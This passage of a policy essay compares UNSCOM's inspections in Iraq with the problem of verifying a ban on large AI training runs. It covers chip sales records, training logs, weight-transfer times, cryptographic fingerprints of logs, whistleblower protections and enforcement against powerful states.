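Suppliers' records should be as useful for chips as they were for Iraq's imported missiles. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip and server makers, and they expect that even a classified government project bought its chips through traceable channels. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could reduce the number of untraced chips to about a million. Smuggling is one reason for the gaps. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s have been smuggled into China.

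A seller's records show where a chip went, but not what its owner computed with it. Inspectors would depend on the owner's logs to learn that, as UNSCOM often depended on Iraqi documents.

A missing log would be weak evidence of a banned training run. The log may be missing because a server crashed or an engineer deleted old files to save space. A company might also withhold it to hide the use of pirated books, or an army might do so to hide a lawful military project. Iraq, too, withheld documents for reasons unrelated to any surviving weapons.

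But inspectors could not ignore even a short gap in the logs. Scher and colleagues estimate that 10,000 H100s could exceed the draft's limit in about 28 hours. If a large data centre lost a day or two of logs, inspectors could therefore not tell from the gap alone whether a complete banned run had taken place. Electricity readings from a meter that the host did not control would help, since they would at least show whether the chips had been working.

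### How files differ from paper

Iraq needed trucks to move its boxes of documents, and satellites and inspectors sometimes saw them. A model's weights can leave a building without anyone opening a door. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each takes up two bytes. The file is then 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Over a link that carries 100 gigabits per second, the transfer takes

16,000 gigabits ÷ 100 gigabits per second = 160 seconds,

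which is less than three minutes. In the 24 hours that the draft gives a host to open a suspected site, the same link could send the file 540 times.

During those 24 hours, the draft would let officials search people and vehicles leaving the site, but it does not mention network traffic. A modern embargo right would also have to cover network cables, by cutting them or limiting their speed. At a thousandth of the speed, 100 megabits per second, the transfer would take more than 44 hours. A limit would be less disruptive than a complete cut, but it would do little to stop the transfer of training logs and code, which are usually far smaller than the weights. Searches at the gate would also have to find storage drives that fit in a pocket.

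None of this prevents the host from deleting a file where it is. Iraqi officers needed nearly two days to burn part of their hidden archive in 1995. A data centre can make an encrypted disk unreadable almost at once by destroying the key, with no smoke or ash. A government preparing for inspections would know that ordinary deletion is less thorough.

Digital records are also harder to eliminate because they are easy to copy. Programmers often have the full history of a project's code on their own machines, and automatic backups may keep logs that nobody remembers. An official who wanted to destroy every copy would have to find them all, and might miss one. An engineer could take away a copy of a training log more easily than an Iraqi scientist could bury centrifuge drawings in a garden.

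Because model weights can be copied, inspectors also cannot draw up a material balance for them the way UNSCOM did for Iraq's missiles. A developer that deletes a banned model in front of inspectors may still have copies elsewhere. Inspectors can account only for physical things, such as chips, or for the hours that chips have run. An AI agreement would therefore do better to prevent banned training than to rely on accounting for the resulting model afterwards.

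### Records lodged in advance

The best protection would be to put some of the evidence outside the host's control before any dispute begins. Cryptographic hashes could do this without revealing secrets. A hash is a short string, typically 32 bytes long, that a program computes from a file of any size. Changing a single letter of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from its hash.

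A data centre could send inspectors a fingerprint of its training log every day. If they later asked for one day's log, they could recompute its fingerprint and see whether anyone had altered it. UNSCOM had no such check on Iraq's document about the warheads at Nibai, which someone may have written after the event.

Scher suggests a signed ledger of an organisation's code along these lines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies the idea to traffic into and out of a data centre. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a cryptographic proof of what a developer trained, though the 2025 draft does not.

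Arms control offers precedents for submitting records early. Baker writes that operators of some nuclear plants tell the IAEA when certain materials arrive, then hold them for a set time so that inspectors can check them at short notice. Under the 1991 START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any equipment needed to play it back.

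A fingerprint can prove that a log existed, but inspectors cannot use it to recover a deleted log. A full encrypted copy held abroad would survive if the original were deleted, but the host could refuse to unlock it if only the host had the key, and would fear a leak if inspectors had the key. A false log also produces a valid fingerprint. Rerunning part of a job can expose some false entries, but only if the operator has declared the job.

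The main weakness is that an undeclared site submits nothing for inspectors to check. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably spot data centres with the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s or more when nobody is trying to hide them, but cannot rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000. A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a twelve-metre shipping container with no distinctive cooling equipment outside, and by Scher and colleagues' figures it would reach the banned level in about four months. Research is even easier to hide. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that about half of the new methods behind two leading models took fewer than eight H100s to develop.

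Fingerprints would therefore be most useful for clearing declared sites of suspicion. That has some value, because Iraq could not clear itself in cases where it seems to have been telling the truth. But a government planning to cheat would have more reason to do so at a site inspectors did not know about.

### Protected whistleblowers

People who work at a secret site could reveal it even if no records show it. Scher and colleagues would require governments to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and would cancel any contract that forbade them to speak. Scher also suggests paying whistleblowers, following an American programme for informants on financial fraud. That programme gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Iraqi scientists had nothing comparable, and some led investigators to hidden papers only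 after the regime had fallen.

A whistleblower could now bring inspectors a whole archive on a small drive, but digital files are easy to forge. A digital fingerprint lodged earlier could show that a leaked log from a declared site was genuine. Files from a secret site would have no such fingerprint, so inspectors would have to check them against the site itself.

The main weakness of relying on insiders is that they may stay silent for years. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme began in 1973 and employed more than 50,000 people, but the first defector to expose it did not leave until 1989, according to Wasil and colleagues. A government can choose loyal staff and threaten their relatives at home, and an offer of asylum does not help insiders who cannot leave the country.

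A secret AI project may also need far fewer people, leaving fewer who could report it. Scher expects AI systems to take over much or all of AI research, after which a hidden project might need little besides chips.

### Agreed consequences for missing records

UNSCOM and Iraq argued for years about what missing records meant, partly because nobody had decided in advance what should happen if records were missing. An IAEA rule partly avoids this problem by allowing the agency to report a country to the Security Council when it cannot verify compliance, without proving that the country has diverted nuclear material. But Baker finds that the agency seems to reserve such reports for cases with fairly clear evidence of a serious violation.

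The 2025 draft has a more practical version of the rule. If inspectors cannot get enough assurance about how chips are being used, the owner must switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. This is a sensible response to ambiguous evidence because it removes the immediate danger without requiring anyone to decide whether a missing log was an accident. It also gives the owner a financial reason to keep good records.

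An agreement could apply the same approach to individual gaps. An operator that promptly reported a lost log might have to rerun the affected jobs, while one that concealed the loss might lose the use of its chips for much longer. If both were treated alike, a strict rule would discourage people from admitting mistakes, as the prospect of longer sanctions did in Iraq.

A more dangerous provision in the draft would let a country sabotage or bomb another's AI facilities, as a last resort, on "credible evidence" of a banned project. The draft does not specify whether missing records could count as such evidence. Missing records alone should not count, because they were a poor sign of whether Iraq was still armed.

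An agreed consequence works only if somebody imposes it. Under the draft, the United States and China could each veto the technical inspectorate's decisions, presumably including an order to switch off their own chips. The rule also cannot be applied at a hidden site, because inspectors do not know there are chips there.

### Powers that nobody could coerce

It took unusual pressure to get even limited cooperation from Iraq, a defeated state under sanctions with hostile aircraft within reach. No council could put the United States or China in that position, because both have nuclear weapons and a veto in the Security Council. Russia's veto was enough, Wasil and colleagues note, to protect Syria from punishment over its chemical weapons, although Syria was a far weaker state.

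Rewards could replace some of this pressure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes allowing advanced chips to be exported only to countries that accept certified regulation. That might persuade a country that has to import its chips. It would have less influence on the United States, which designs most advanced chips, or on China, which is building its own supply chain.

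The strongest reason for the two leading powers to produce records would probably be that each could see the other's logs by opening its own. START I worked this way, and neither side had to defeat the other first. But such an exchange can stop for reasons unrelated to the weapons. Russia halted inspections under a later treaty, New START, in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States responded by revoking Russian inspectors' visas. Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's warhead limits, but this was harder to check without inspections.
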